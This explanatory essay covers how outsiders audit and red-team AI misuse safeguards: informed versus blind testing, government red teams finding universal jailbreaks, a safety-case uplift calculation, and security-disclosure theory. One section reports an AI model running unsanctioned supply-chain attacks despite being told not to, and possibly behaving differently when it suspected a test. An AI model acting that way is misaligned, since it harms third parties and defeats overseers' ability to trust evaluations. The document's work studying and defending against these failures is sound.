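An auditor who knows which safeguard a developer claims to use can check whether the product actually runs it. What a developer claims and what the product runs can differ without anyone intending to deceive. Yang requested a particular Claude model as one of the judges, but an earlier version answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded for each call. The switches were unevenly spread across the test sets and overturned one of the rules Yang set in advance for the analysis. An older set of results in the same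 study didn't include the model name, so nobody could check it for switches.

To catch a substitution like this, an auditor needs the developer's statement of which version should be running and a record of which version ran. Disclosure at the level of identity and design provides the statement. For open guardrails, black-box identification could provide an outside check, and the 2025 version of the paper by Yang and colleagues mentions auditing a guardrail's origin as one use of the technique. A match would not confirm the operating settings, though, and the right guardrail would still let most harmful requests through if its threshold were set far too high.

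### Testing again after a change

Safeguards change often, and an auditor who knows what changed doesn't have to repeat the whole audit. Suppose the furniture shop raises its guardrail's threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, so the guardrail blocks fewer requests. The auditor should retest the guardrail and the model, which will now receive requests that the guardrail used to stop. The auditor probably doesn't need to repeat the earlier check that staff were reviewing flagged accounts within a day. An auditor who didn't know about the change would see only that the refusal rate had fallen and would have to search for the cause.

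Some small changes require a full retest. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat a system as different if its safeguard layers are reordered, since one layer can alter what the next one receives.

The auditor also needs to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts unchanged, with the model set to choose its most likely next word at every step, and 6.3% of the responses still differed. The AI model they used to grade responses also changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated pairs. If failures rise by two percentage points in a retest with a new setting, the setting may not be the cause. Running the old configuration twice would show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

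### Blind and informed tests

Information from the developer can also mislead an auditor, because a coverage list contains only the threats the developer thought of. An auditor who plans tests from the furniture shop's list may spend two weeks confirming that the guardrail catches refund fraud and never test whether the bot will promise a customer a sofa for one dollar.

Auditors who reuse a developer's test code can also repeat its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the code released with one defence had only a single field for each request, so it could not distinguish the disguised attack from the plain request behind it. Anyone who reused the code unchanged would give the defence information it would not have in deployment, and so overstate its benefit. The researchers found related weaknesses in other released test code, but no published result that these had distorted.

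A blind test, in which the testers know only what an ordinary user would know, avoids both problems. Blind testers choose their own targets and face roughly the same difficulties as an attacker without inside information. But their results are harder to interpret, because the testers can't easily tell which layer stopped them. If they find nothing, they may have missed a gap that a coverage list would have shown them.

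An auditor learns more from running both an informed test and a blind one. If the informed team gets past the safeguards in two hours and an equally skilled blind team fails for two weeks, the system's protection depends heavily on attackers not learning its configuration. If the blind team finds a serious flaw that the informed team missed, the developer's documents probably have a gap, and the auditor should look for more flaws of that kind. The same people can run both tests, but they have to do the blind one first because they can't forget the documents once they have read them. If there is money for only one test, an informed one is usually the better choice, since its testers can still decide to look beyond the documents.

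The overlap between two separate teams' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose the informed team finds 20 flaws, the blind team finds 10, and 5 are the same. The blind team found a quarter of the flaws that the informed team found. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 40, so the teams have found 25 and missed 15. This estimate again assumes independence, here between the two teams. Both teams are likely to find the easiest flaws, which increases the overlap, so they have probably missed more than 15.

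## What red teams found when developers gave them the details

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have tested commercial safeguards with far more inside information than an attacker would normally have. Anthropic described its work with them in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, and OpenAI did so in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on September 12, 2025.

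### What the testers received

| Resource | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype safeguards | Early versions of its classifiers, before release | Non-public prototypes of its safeguard systems |
| Models without safeguards | A range from fully unprotected to fully protected | "Helpful-only" versions that lacked certain guardrails |
| Documents | Safeguard architecture, known vulnerabilities, internal reports, detailed content rules | Details of safeguard design, internal guidance on biological misuse |
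| A view of the filters' decisions | Classifier scores | The written reasoning of its monitor models |
| Suspended enforcement | Its account does not mention bans | Account bans and selected other safeguards switched off |

A helpful-only model is one the developer has trained to answer every request. If the protected product answers a harmful request vaguely, testers can compare that answer with the helpful-only model's and judge how much real help the product gave.

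Classifier scores and monitor reasoning give red teams information that a refusal alone doesn't. A monitor is a language model that judges whether a conversation breaks the rules and writes out its reasons. OpenAI says reading this reasoning helped AISI identify vulnerabilities more efficiently. OpenAI could also switch off individual safeguards, so AISI could test parts of the system separately instead of inferring from the product's replies which layer had blocked a request.

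### What they found

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week. After each round OpenAI strengthened its prototypes, and AISI attacked them again.

AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to some by fixing its policy enforcement, and to others by training its classifiers further. One set of flaws in the product's configuration let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testing the classifiers separately could easily have missed these flaws.

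Both government teams tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the guardrails the company uses to detect and stop jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release. One, a universal jailbreak, led Anthropic to restructure its safeguard architecture. Anthropic says it did this to address the whole class of weakness instead of patching only that one method.

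CAISI also looked for conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped it understand the system's architecture, and it later attacked the released product. It found two flaws that it first considered harmless because other protections blocked their use. After further analysis, it combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination succeeded about half the time. This could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

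### No comparison group

Both companies conclude that deep access improved the testing. Anthropic says its documents let testers aim at valuable targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". This is plausible, but neither company reports what equally skilled testers would have found without the documents, scores and suspended bans.

These accounts also come from the developers themselves. OpenAI counts the reports but doesn't say how many were serious, Anthropic gives no count, and neither says how many hours the government teams spent. The governments add little to these accounts. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and safeguard details, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts for the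 results.

Anthropic says its public bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, produce many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtler problems that require deep technical knowledge. But the specialists differ from the bounty hunters in skill as well as access, so the comparison cannot show how much the access helped.

A proper comparison would give a blind team and an informed team of equal skill the same version of the system and the same amount of time. The developer would have to leave the system unchanged until both teams finished, which conflicts with the rapid cycle of testing and repair that OpenAI credits for much of the benefit. Other teams could each receive a single resource, such as classifier scores without documents. Their results would help show whether the scores alone are enough, which matters to a developer that worries about handing over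 its design notes.

AISI does not seem to have published such a comparison since, judging by the titles in its list of red-team posts from February 2025 to September 2026.

### How much effort an attack takes

AISI has published newer figures on effort, although they compare systems rather than levels of knowledge of the safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But an expert needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one leading system as in another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly describes the change across several generations of models as a rise from minutes to several hours.

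The increase doesn't apply to AI systems in general. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, an AISI researcher says that resistance varies widely with the kind of request, the company and the tester's access. For one model, a jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse took about five hours. The speaker attributes the improvement to companies' targeted investment, for instance in separate classifiers, rather than to models becoming more capable. A newer model may therefore be no harder to jailbreak than an older one if its developer hasn't invested in the relevant safeguards.

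Hours of expert work are also an unstable measure of how hard an attack is, because automation can reduce the work needed. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, an attack that once took an expert a day might take a less skilled person an hour of attention and some computing time.

### When testers know more than attackers

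OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have the monitors' reasoning or the safeguard designs, and would face bans. It concludes that malicious users would find it much harder to encounter some of the failures AISI found. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but AISI's own view, as OpenAI reports it, gives the claim some support. Towards the end of the rapid testing, AISI could find universal attacks on the full moderation system only by using sophisticated techniques and after raising many flags. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who raised that many.

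The claim covers "certain failures", so a reader of a red-team report needs to know which ones. If a tester needed thousands of classifier scores to find a flaw, outsiders would struggle to find it too. But an outsider could find a gap like the furniture shop's unchecked photographs with a single upload. Testers can help by recording, for each flaw, which inside information they used and how many flags they raised.

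Attackers also have advantages that a red team lacks. There may be thousands of them, they can keep trying for as long as the product exists, and they can share what works. A team of ten with excellent documents might miss a flaw that one of 50,000 curious users finds by accident. Results from informed testers therefore don't necessarily show the worst that attackers could do.

Inside information mainly makes an attack easier to find, and has much less effect on how easy the attack is to use. Suppose an expert with classifier scores needs three weeks to develop a universal jailbreak, and outsiders would need a year. If someone posts a working version online, anyone can use it the same day. Outsiders' lack of inside information delays the first discovery, which gives the developer time to repair the flaw.

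Informed testing also gives the developer results that remain useful if the design documents leak. If a red team with the full documents still needed weeks to get past the safeguards, the test already accounts for the advantage an attacker would gain from the same documents. Results from uninformed testers would be much less useful after a leak.

### AISI's five principles

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its general method for evaluating safeguards in February 2025, in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, along with a template of questions for developers. A developer following the method states its requirements, describes its safeguards, gathers evidence, plans reassessment and judges whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Besides red-teaming, AISI accepts evidence from tests on existing sets of harmful requests and from automated attacks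 by other AI systems. It also sees value in letting outsiders criticise the developer's final justification and in publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

The Institute also sees value in stating any assumptions behind the requirements. For example, a developer that assumes attackers don't know its classifier's threshold should say so, since the evidence gathered later may depend on that assumption.

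The principles don't specify how much resistance is enough. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI asks what developers should measure and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk. It proposes answering these questions with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### The example safety case, step by step

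*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a chosen threshold. The safety case concerns novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts a project as an attempt if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.

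To measure the red team's effort, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Each red teamer then tries to get useful answers to them, in any order and with any wording. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to the help an unprotected model would give. This produces a curve for each red teamer that relates time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

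The measurement is useful only if the testers try hard. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people with a record of evading safeguards and paying them for success. They also suggest making sure the testers own no shares in the developer, because someone who would profit from the product's release has a reason to stop looking for flaws.

Clymer and colleagues require the red team to know at least as much about the safeguards as novice attackers will. If the developer plans to publish a description of the safeguards at release, the testers need that description during the test. When the red team knows more than the attackers would, Clymer and colleagues don't scale its results down, so the extra knowledge serves as a margin of safety.

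**Adding the time lost to bans.** During the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. Actually banning them would waste their time and make the results erratic. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust this figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. This method treats a ban as a delay, unlike the ban-survival calculation for attackers, which gave the chance of finishing on a single account.

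The developer in the example also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours against newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester who found a jailbreak could use it to get every request on the list fulfilled before the next update. A real novice working through a long project would have no reason to do this. During the test, the developer also updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests, because its experts think a novice could use at most three in a day.

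**Estimating the remaining misuse.** Clymer and colleagues call the last part an uplift model, because it estimates how much the assistant adds to the harm that people would cause anyway. They write the risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after the attacker has invested time t, and f(t) describes how much time different attackers are willing to invest. The developer works out R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift.

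The red team's result enters through p(t). If a novice can use Q answers per day from an unprotected assistant, getting r answers takes r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days of evasion. The model then assumes

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

which means that the attacker gets the same benefit from the same answers but receives them later. Attackers who run out of patience before they have enough answers fail.

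### The calculation with invented numbers

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a large bank-fraud campaign, and each gives up after 60 working days. Without a chatbot, each day of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, so 6 of the 100 succeed. An unprotected chatbot gives one useful answer a day and raises the daily gain to 0.3 points, so 18 succeed. The developer will accept at most 4 additional successful campaigns a year.

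In the main test, the red team gets 40 requests answered and spends 20 days finding ways past the safeguards, or half a day per answer. An attacker would then need a day and a half per answer and get 40 answers in 60 days. Those answers help an attacker as much as 40 days with the unprotected chatbot, so 12 of the 100 attackers succeed. This is 6 more than would succeed without the chatbot, which exceeds the limit.

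The red team would also have lost 20 accounts, and the separate team finds that replacing an account takes a day. Bans therefore add 20 days, or another half day per answer. An attacker now gets 30 answers in 60 days, and 9 of the 100 succeed. The uplift falls to 3, which is within the limit.

Finally, suppose inside information made the red team twice as efficient as a real attacker, who would need twice the search time and lose twice as many accounts. Each answer would then take two extra days, attackers would get only 20 answers, and 6 would succeed, the same number as without the chatbot.

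| Scenario | Extra days per answer | Answers in 60 days | Successes per 100 attempts | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | – | 6 | – |
| Unprotected chatbot | 0 | 60 | 18 | 12 |
| Safeguards, without counting bans | 0.5 | 40 | 12 | 6 |
| Safeguards and bans | 1 | 30 | 9 | 3 |
| Safeguards and bans, attackers half as efficient as testers | 2 | 20 | 6 | 0 |

A developer that lowers the result to account for the testers' extra knowledge can report that its product adds no risk. But without a comparison of informed and uninformed testers, the factor of two is a guess. Under the rule Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer would report an uplift of 3.

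If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that takes no effort to use, attackers can again get 60 answers, and the yearly uplift returns to 12. Suppose for simplicity that successful campaigns are spread evenly over the year. If the developer takes one month to repair the flaw, the year's total is 3.75 (11 months at a rate of 3 a year plus one month at a rate of 12 a year), which is still acceptable. If the repair takes two months, the total is 4.5.

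Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps testing after release and corrects any dangerous deployment within a month, if necessary by restricting access. In one simulation with example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. They acknowledge that this approach would not work for harms that someone could cause within a few days or with a few requests.

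The inputs are hard to estimate too. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with very uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, although developers can choose cautious values. One assumption is that attackers will ask the protected assistant the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unprotected one. The worked example also assumes that the chance of success grows in proportion to time, so only attackers' average patience matters. If success came mostly after long effort, a few very persistent attackers could account for most of the risk.

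### Which safeguards were on

The table lists an uplift of 12, 6 or 3 for the same product, depending on which safeguards the calculation includes, so anyone who reports a test result has to say which safeguards were running. AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra show how easily a reader could misinterpret a result without that information.

AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which means tampering with software that other people rely on when its task doesn't permit this. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The tests ran in a simulation. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers to see the full range of the model's behaviour, according to its paper, *Evaluating Whether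 GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). AISI adds that the safeguards would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

The rates are evidence that the model's training did not reliably prevent these attacks in the simulation, and that Astra was more prone to them than its predecessors. This matters for any operator that runs Astra with weaker safeguards. But the 29.2% rate doesn't show how often the public product would complete an attack. If the classifiers stopped a hypothetical 90% of the attacks, the rate in the same simulation would be about 2.9%, and if they stopped 99%, it would be about 0.3%. The headline results don't include a measurement of the share they stop. OpenAI also uses tools to monitor all of the public product's work for misaligned behaviour, which might stop further attacks.

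Even a rate measured with every safeguard running would apply only to the situations AISI simulated, not to everyday use. AISI also says the model may have behaved differently when it noticed signs of a simulation. This could make the measured rate too high or too low.

A single document can also contain figures for different configurations. The jailbreak scores in Astra's system card come from the model alone, whereas OpenAI tested the model's behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. OpenAI labels both, but a comparison that omitted the labels would hide the fact that one score reflects a single layer of protection and the other reflects several.

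In December 2026, AISI published another test of models without their safeguards. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that no security staff responded to the attack and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

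Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, does not mention that the model's safeguards were off, although the article does. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do. Customers may be able to get less from the public versions, which have guardrails against cyberattacks that the tested ones lacked.

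## When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Red teams that receive a developer's design documents test the system as if attackers had those documents too. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the same idea for military ciphers, writing that a cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Claude Shannon later restated this as "The enemy knows the system being used". Users of such a system need to hide only the key, a secret value that they can replace if it leaks.

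Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule about design, though people often read it as an instruction to publish everything. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain that transparency in computer security does not require disclosing every detail. They accept that hiding the design of a well-protected system can make attacks harder, because attackers first have to work out how it operates, but they object to secrecy as the main protection. By this standard, the invented furniture shop should build its bot to withstand a fraudster who has read all about the input guardrail, and can then still keep its threshold of 0.80 secret.

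Guardrails can't fully meet the standard because they contain nothing that works like a key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, whereas a threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimals has about 100. The shop can change its threshold as easily as a user can change a key, but an attacker has far fewer values to try. Some of the protection also comes from attackers not knowing which requests the classifier misjudges, and the shop can't fix those errors quickly. An operator therefore has to estimate how much a disclosure would help each side.

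### What attackers learn from each attempt

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire set out to reconcile two slogans. Many programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while people in the Second World War were told that loose lips sink ships. Swire rates a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and defenders, which gives four cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
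|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

The value of secrecy depends largely on how often attackers can try. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but it stops working if trespassers can come back, learn from each visit and tell others. In another example, a software designer sets traps on eleven of the twelve routes into a program, and each trap permanently freezes the attacker's copy. An attacker with a single copy has an 11 in 12 chance of losing it on the first try, but one who can keep getting new copies loses at most eleven before finding the open route.

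Chatbots usually face repeated attacks, especially where new accounts cost cents. Swire suggests that defenders make each attack resemble a first one by changing their defenses, for instance by filling in old pit traps and digging new ones. A chatbot operator does something similar when it changes a threshold or retrains a guardrail.

Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because an intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it. Account monitoring is similar, since an attacker may learn nothing about it until they are banned. An attacker who gets a refusal, however, learns at once that something blocked the request. By this reasoning, operators have better grounds for keeping quiet about their monitoring than about their filters.

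The model is hard to apply quantitatively. In a comment on security specialist Adam Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. An operator that prefers secrecy can therefore assume that attackers learn very little.

Security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) raised another objection on a mailing list, arguing that an attacker needs only one copy of a program because they can run it as often as necessary. Swire replied that this fails when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. Aitel's point holds for open guardrails, and Swire's holds for proprietary ones that run on the operator's servers.

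Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when many third parties use a system, its owner can't inform only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to install better defences. The maker of an open guardrail is in roughly this position. A company that runs its own guardrail on its own servers is closer to the military case, because it can change its defences without telling outsiders. Such a company gains from disclosure mainly if outsiders find flaws that its staff missed.

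Companies may also keep secrets for competitive reasons. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up article, analyses the security and competitive motives separately. A vendor that declines to describe its guardrail "for security" may also want to stop rivals from copying it.

### When openness helps both sides equally

The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under certain conditions, openness does not affect security in the long run. He used a reliability-growth model, which predicts how often a product fails as testers find and remove its flaws.

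Let ε be the chance that one random test reveals a particular flaw. The chance that the flaw survives t tests is then e^(−εt). Anderson shows that in large systems after long testing, the number of flaws with a rate near ε is roughly K/ε, so flaws that are hard to find far outnumber easy ones. K depends on the initial quality of the product. Adding up the flaws that remain gives the chance E that the next test reveals one:

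E(t) = ∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε ≈ K/t

Ten times as much testing therefore makes failures ten times rarer.

Suppose secrecy makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If only attackers face this difficulty, their chance per attempt falls to K/(λt). But if testers face it too, their t tests find only as many flaws as t/λ tests would with disclosure. An attacker who knows the safeguards would then have a chance of λK/t per attempt. For an attacker who doesn't, that chance is divided by λ, which brings it back to K/t, the same as with full disclosure.

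The table applies this to an invented guardrail with K = 2, t = 10,000 and λ = 4. A λ of 4 is realistic for ordinary software, since Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a later version of the argument, cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems.

| Who knows the guardrail's design | Chance that an attacker's next attempt finds a flaw |
|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 1 in 5,000 |
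| Neither | 1 in 5,000 |
| Only testers | 1 in 20,000 |
| Only attackers | 1 in 1,250 |

The defender does best when testers know how the safeguards are designed and attackers don't, and worst when attackers learn the design from a leak while testers work without it.

Secrecy can hamper defenders as well as attackers. A developer's own staff always know the design, but Anderson argues that outsiders do most of the testing of a large commercial product. Suppose 30 employees test for 1,500 hours each, or 45,000 hours in all, and 30,000 outsiders test for 300 hours each, or 9 million in all. Even if an outside hour is worth a hundredth of an inside one, the outsiders contribute twice as much. This argument fits popular chatbots better than the furniture shop's bot, because the shop's customers come to buy furniture and will rarely report the bot's flaws.

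Anderson's result assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent and identically distributed, that people find them at random, and that the vendor fixes each one as soon as someone finds it. He offers the result mainly as a way to identify what matters when these conditions fail, and he describes many ways they do.

Vendors often delay repairs. IBM once fixed faults in its mainframe operating systems only the eighth time someone reported them, according to a study Anderson cites. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent that time arguing internally about which department was to blame.

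Flaws can also be related, so finding one leads to others. The design of the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs was fairly obscure for about 20 years, and few outsiders studied it. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. Secrecy delayed the attacks, but it also kept away people who might have found the flaws while the design was new.

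Attackers have a further advantage when a system has many rare flaws. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who tests for a million hours removes about 1,000 flaws, and the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only 0.1%.

The model also fits at least one real comparison badly. When Anderson wrote, Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, so under the model it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable, but each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. He suggests that differences in code quality and testing effectiveness offset this advantage. If those differences can shift the result by a factor of ten or more, they may matter more than openness.

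### Rules that people can satisfy cheaply

Anderson's attackers look for flaws in a rule, but people can also defeat a rule that works exactly as designed. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a jury, which publishes a classifier f, and a contestant, who can change an input x into y at a cost c(x, y). The contestant chooses the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y), where f(y) is higher if the classifier accepts the input. The jury wants f(y) to match the correct classification of the original x.

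Suppose the furniture shop automatically refunds $400 to any account that is at least a month old, because fraudsters mostly use new accounts. If keeping an account alive costs $5 a month, a fraudster who knows the rule pays $5 and collects $400, so the rule is useful only while fraudsters don't know it. If the shop instead pays a refund only after the sofa is back in its warehouse, a fraudster can satisfy the rule only by returning the sofa, which isn't fraud. The shop can publish this second rule without losing anything.

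Account age is a proxy, meaning that it tends to accompany fraud but isn't part of it. Publishing a rule does the most damage when people can change the feature it measures for less than they gain and still do the harm. Whoever sets the rule can make it stricter, but that also burdens honest people. If waiting costs $5 a month, the shop would have to require accounts to be 80 months old before waiting cost as much as the $400 refund, and honest customers would wait more than six years for their money.

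Guardrails fall between these two rules. An input guardrail checks the wording of a request, which an attacker may be able to change while keeping the same aim. An output guardrail can check the harmful text itself. An attacker who removes the password request from a fake bank email may get it past the guardrail, but the email won't collect any passwords. Operators can therefore reveal more about guardrails that measure the harm more closely.

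Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for finding a nearly optimal classifier for one broad class of cost functions, and prove that the general problem is computationally intractable. The classifier's designer also has to know how hard it is for the people being classified to change their inputs. For a chatbot, this means knowing how much effort it takes to disguise a request, which operators can only estimate.

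### Whether defenders can use what they learn

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines how attackers and defenders can use published AI research. Publication helps attackers only if they can absorb and apply the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. Defenders must be able to absorb and apply it too, but they also need a defence that works, the resources to find it and a way to get it to everyone at risk.

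These conditions often hold for ordinary software, because a vendor can write a patch and send it to its users. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed conclusions from debates about software flaws, where disclosure often favours defence, but cannot assume the same holds for AI research. For example, no company can issue a patch that stops people from believing a faked voice on the telephone.

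The same questions apply to the settings of a particular product, although their framework is about research. A large developer that publishes its guardrail's design has engineers who can respond when outsiders report a weakness, but the furniture shop may have nobody who would understand the report.

### Four verdicts on naming a guardrail

Suppose the furniture shop considers publishing the name of the open classifier it used to build its input guardrail. This disclosure falls under identity and design on the five-step scale. The four models involve different questions about the disclosure and don't all lead to the same answer.

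| Model | Deciding question | Verdict on publishing the name | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swire | Could attackers soon learn the name anyway? | Little harm, but little benefit either | Retraining that makes the classifier hard to identify |
| Anderson | Does openness speed up testers as much as attackers? | No difference in the long run | Few outside testers, or slow repairs |
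| Hardt and colleagues | Can attackers cheaply change what the guardrail measures? | Keep the name private | A guardrail that judges the harmful act itself |
| Shevlane and Dafoe | Can defenders turn the name into better protection? | Keep the name private | A capable security team, or a supplier that makes repairs |

Swire's verdict relies on Yang and colleagues' finding that outsiders can identify some open guardrails by testing. Attackers skilled enough to do this gain little from an announcement, but less skilled ones gain more.

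*Strategic Classification* reaches a different conclusion because naming an open classifier reveals most of the decision rule. This objection would nearly disappear if the guardrail were proprietary. Anderson's model and Shevlane and Dafoe's framework give different answers about the shop mainly because Anderson assumes immediate repairs, while Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether anyone can make them.

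Keeping the name private seems better for this shop because its guardrail relies on wording, and the shop has few outside testers and probably can't repair a classifier quickly. A large AI developer with thousands of outside testers and a team that retrains its guardrails could reasonably disclose it. Either could also give the name to an auditor without publishing it, which was the best case in Anderson's arithmetic.

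### What AI can learn from computer security

Hall and colleagues see more promise in openness than Shevlane and Dafoe do, although they warn against copying the security field's procedures exactly. They recommend that AI developers publish threat models, which state what a system protects against, under what conditions, and what it does not cover. Anyone who thinks of a new threat should be able to check whether the developer has covered it. Businesses that rely on the system could then avoid using it where it is weak.

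Such a statement would also reveal gaps, such as the furniture shop's unchecked photographs. Writing it might make the shop notice the gap, which it could then close before publishing. A developer that can't quickly close a gap has a stronger reason to tell only the businesses that rely on the system.

Hall and colleagues also point to the benefits of letting many people examine a system, which programmers sum up as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Security companies now run prize challenges and pay for reports of flaws. In earlier decades, researchers who reported flaws more often met legal threats. But the full version of the paper cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix flaws promptly. Anderson likewise doubts that volunteers will give the dull parts of a system as much attention as a hostile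 government might.

Their last argument is about public trust. Most people can't judge how encryption or an AI model works, and many can't avoid systems that their bank, employer or government has chosen. Hall and colleagues argue that open practices let experts check such systems on everyone's behalf, as certification does in civil engineering. This reason for disclosure would hold even if openness helped attackers and defenders equally.

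They also concede several differences between AI and ordinary security:

- An AI model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may include private material that the developer can't lawfully publish. Security engineers can usually describe a system without revealing the data inside it.
- It may be unclear whom to tell about a flaw. If a model reveals text that it memorised in training, the developer, the owner of the text and the people it describes may all have an interest, and those interests can conflict.
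- Developers have to trade the privacy of training data against performance, and a change that improves one can damage the other in unexpected ways.
- Disclosing the measures that developers use to train models and add guardrails can make them easier to game.

Hardt and colleagues model the problem of a system that becomes less useful merely because people know in full how it works. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research. They still see important benefits in publishing measures with this weakness, because outsiders who can't see them get a seriously incomplete picture of the system.

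### Flaws that retraining may not remove

All these arguments for openness depend on defenders being able to repair what testers find. In ordinary software, a programmer who finds a missing check can often add it, and the flaw disappears from every updated copy. A learned classifier has no single line to correct, so its developer usually retrains it on the request that got through and on similar ones. Retraining may leave similar flaws in place and may cause new wrongful refusals. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than cybersecurity, because its flaws are similarly hard to fix.

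Anderson assumes that repairs always work, but his model can also handle repairs that sometimes fail. Suppose that each time someone finds a flaw, the repair works with probability q. The chance that a flaw survives t tests becomes e^(−qεt), and the long-run failure rate rises from K/t to K/(qt). If only one repair in ten works, the guardrail fails ten times as often in the long run. λ still cancels out, so the increase is the same for open and closed guardrails.

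However, the long run takes much longer to arrive. If ε now stands for the rate of the flaw that is easiest to find, attackers on an open guardrail succeed more often than those on a closed one by a factor of

(1 − e^(−qεt)) / (1 − e^(−qεt/λ))

The table uses λ = 4 again and assumes that the easiest flaw turns up once in 100 tests.

| Tests so far | Attackers' advantage from openness if every repair works | Advantage if one repair in ten works |
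|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 100 | 2.9 times | 3.9 times |
| 1,000 | 1.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 10,000 | 1.0 times | 1.1 times |

With poor repairs, the attackers' advantage takes ten times as much testing to fade. If the developer replaces the guardrail with a newly trained one before then, the new one may have new flaws, and testing has to start over. Secrecy could then remain useful for as long as the product exists. If no repair ever works, disclosure gives attackers a permanent advantage without helping defenders.

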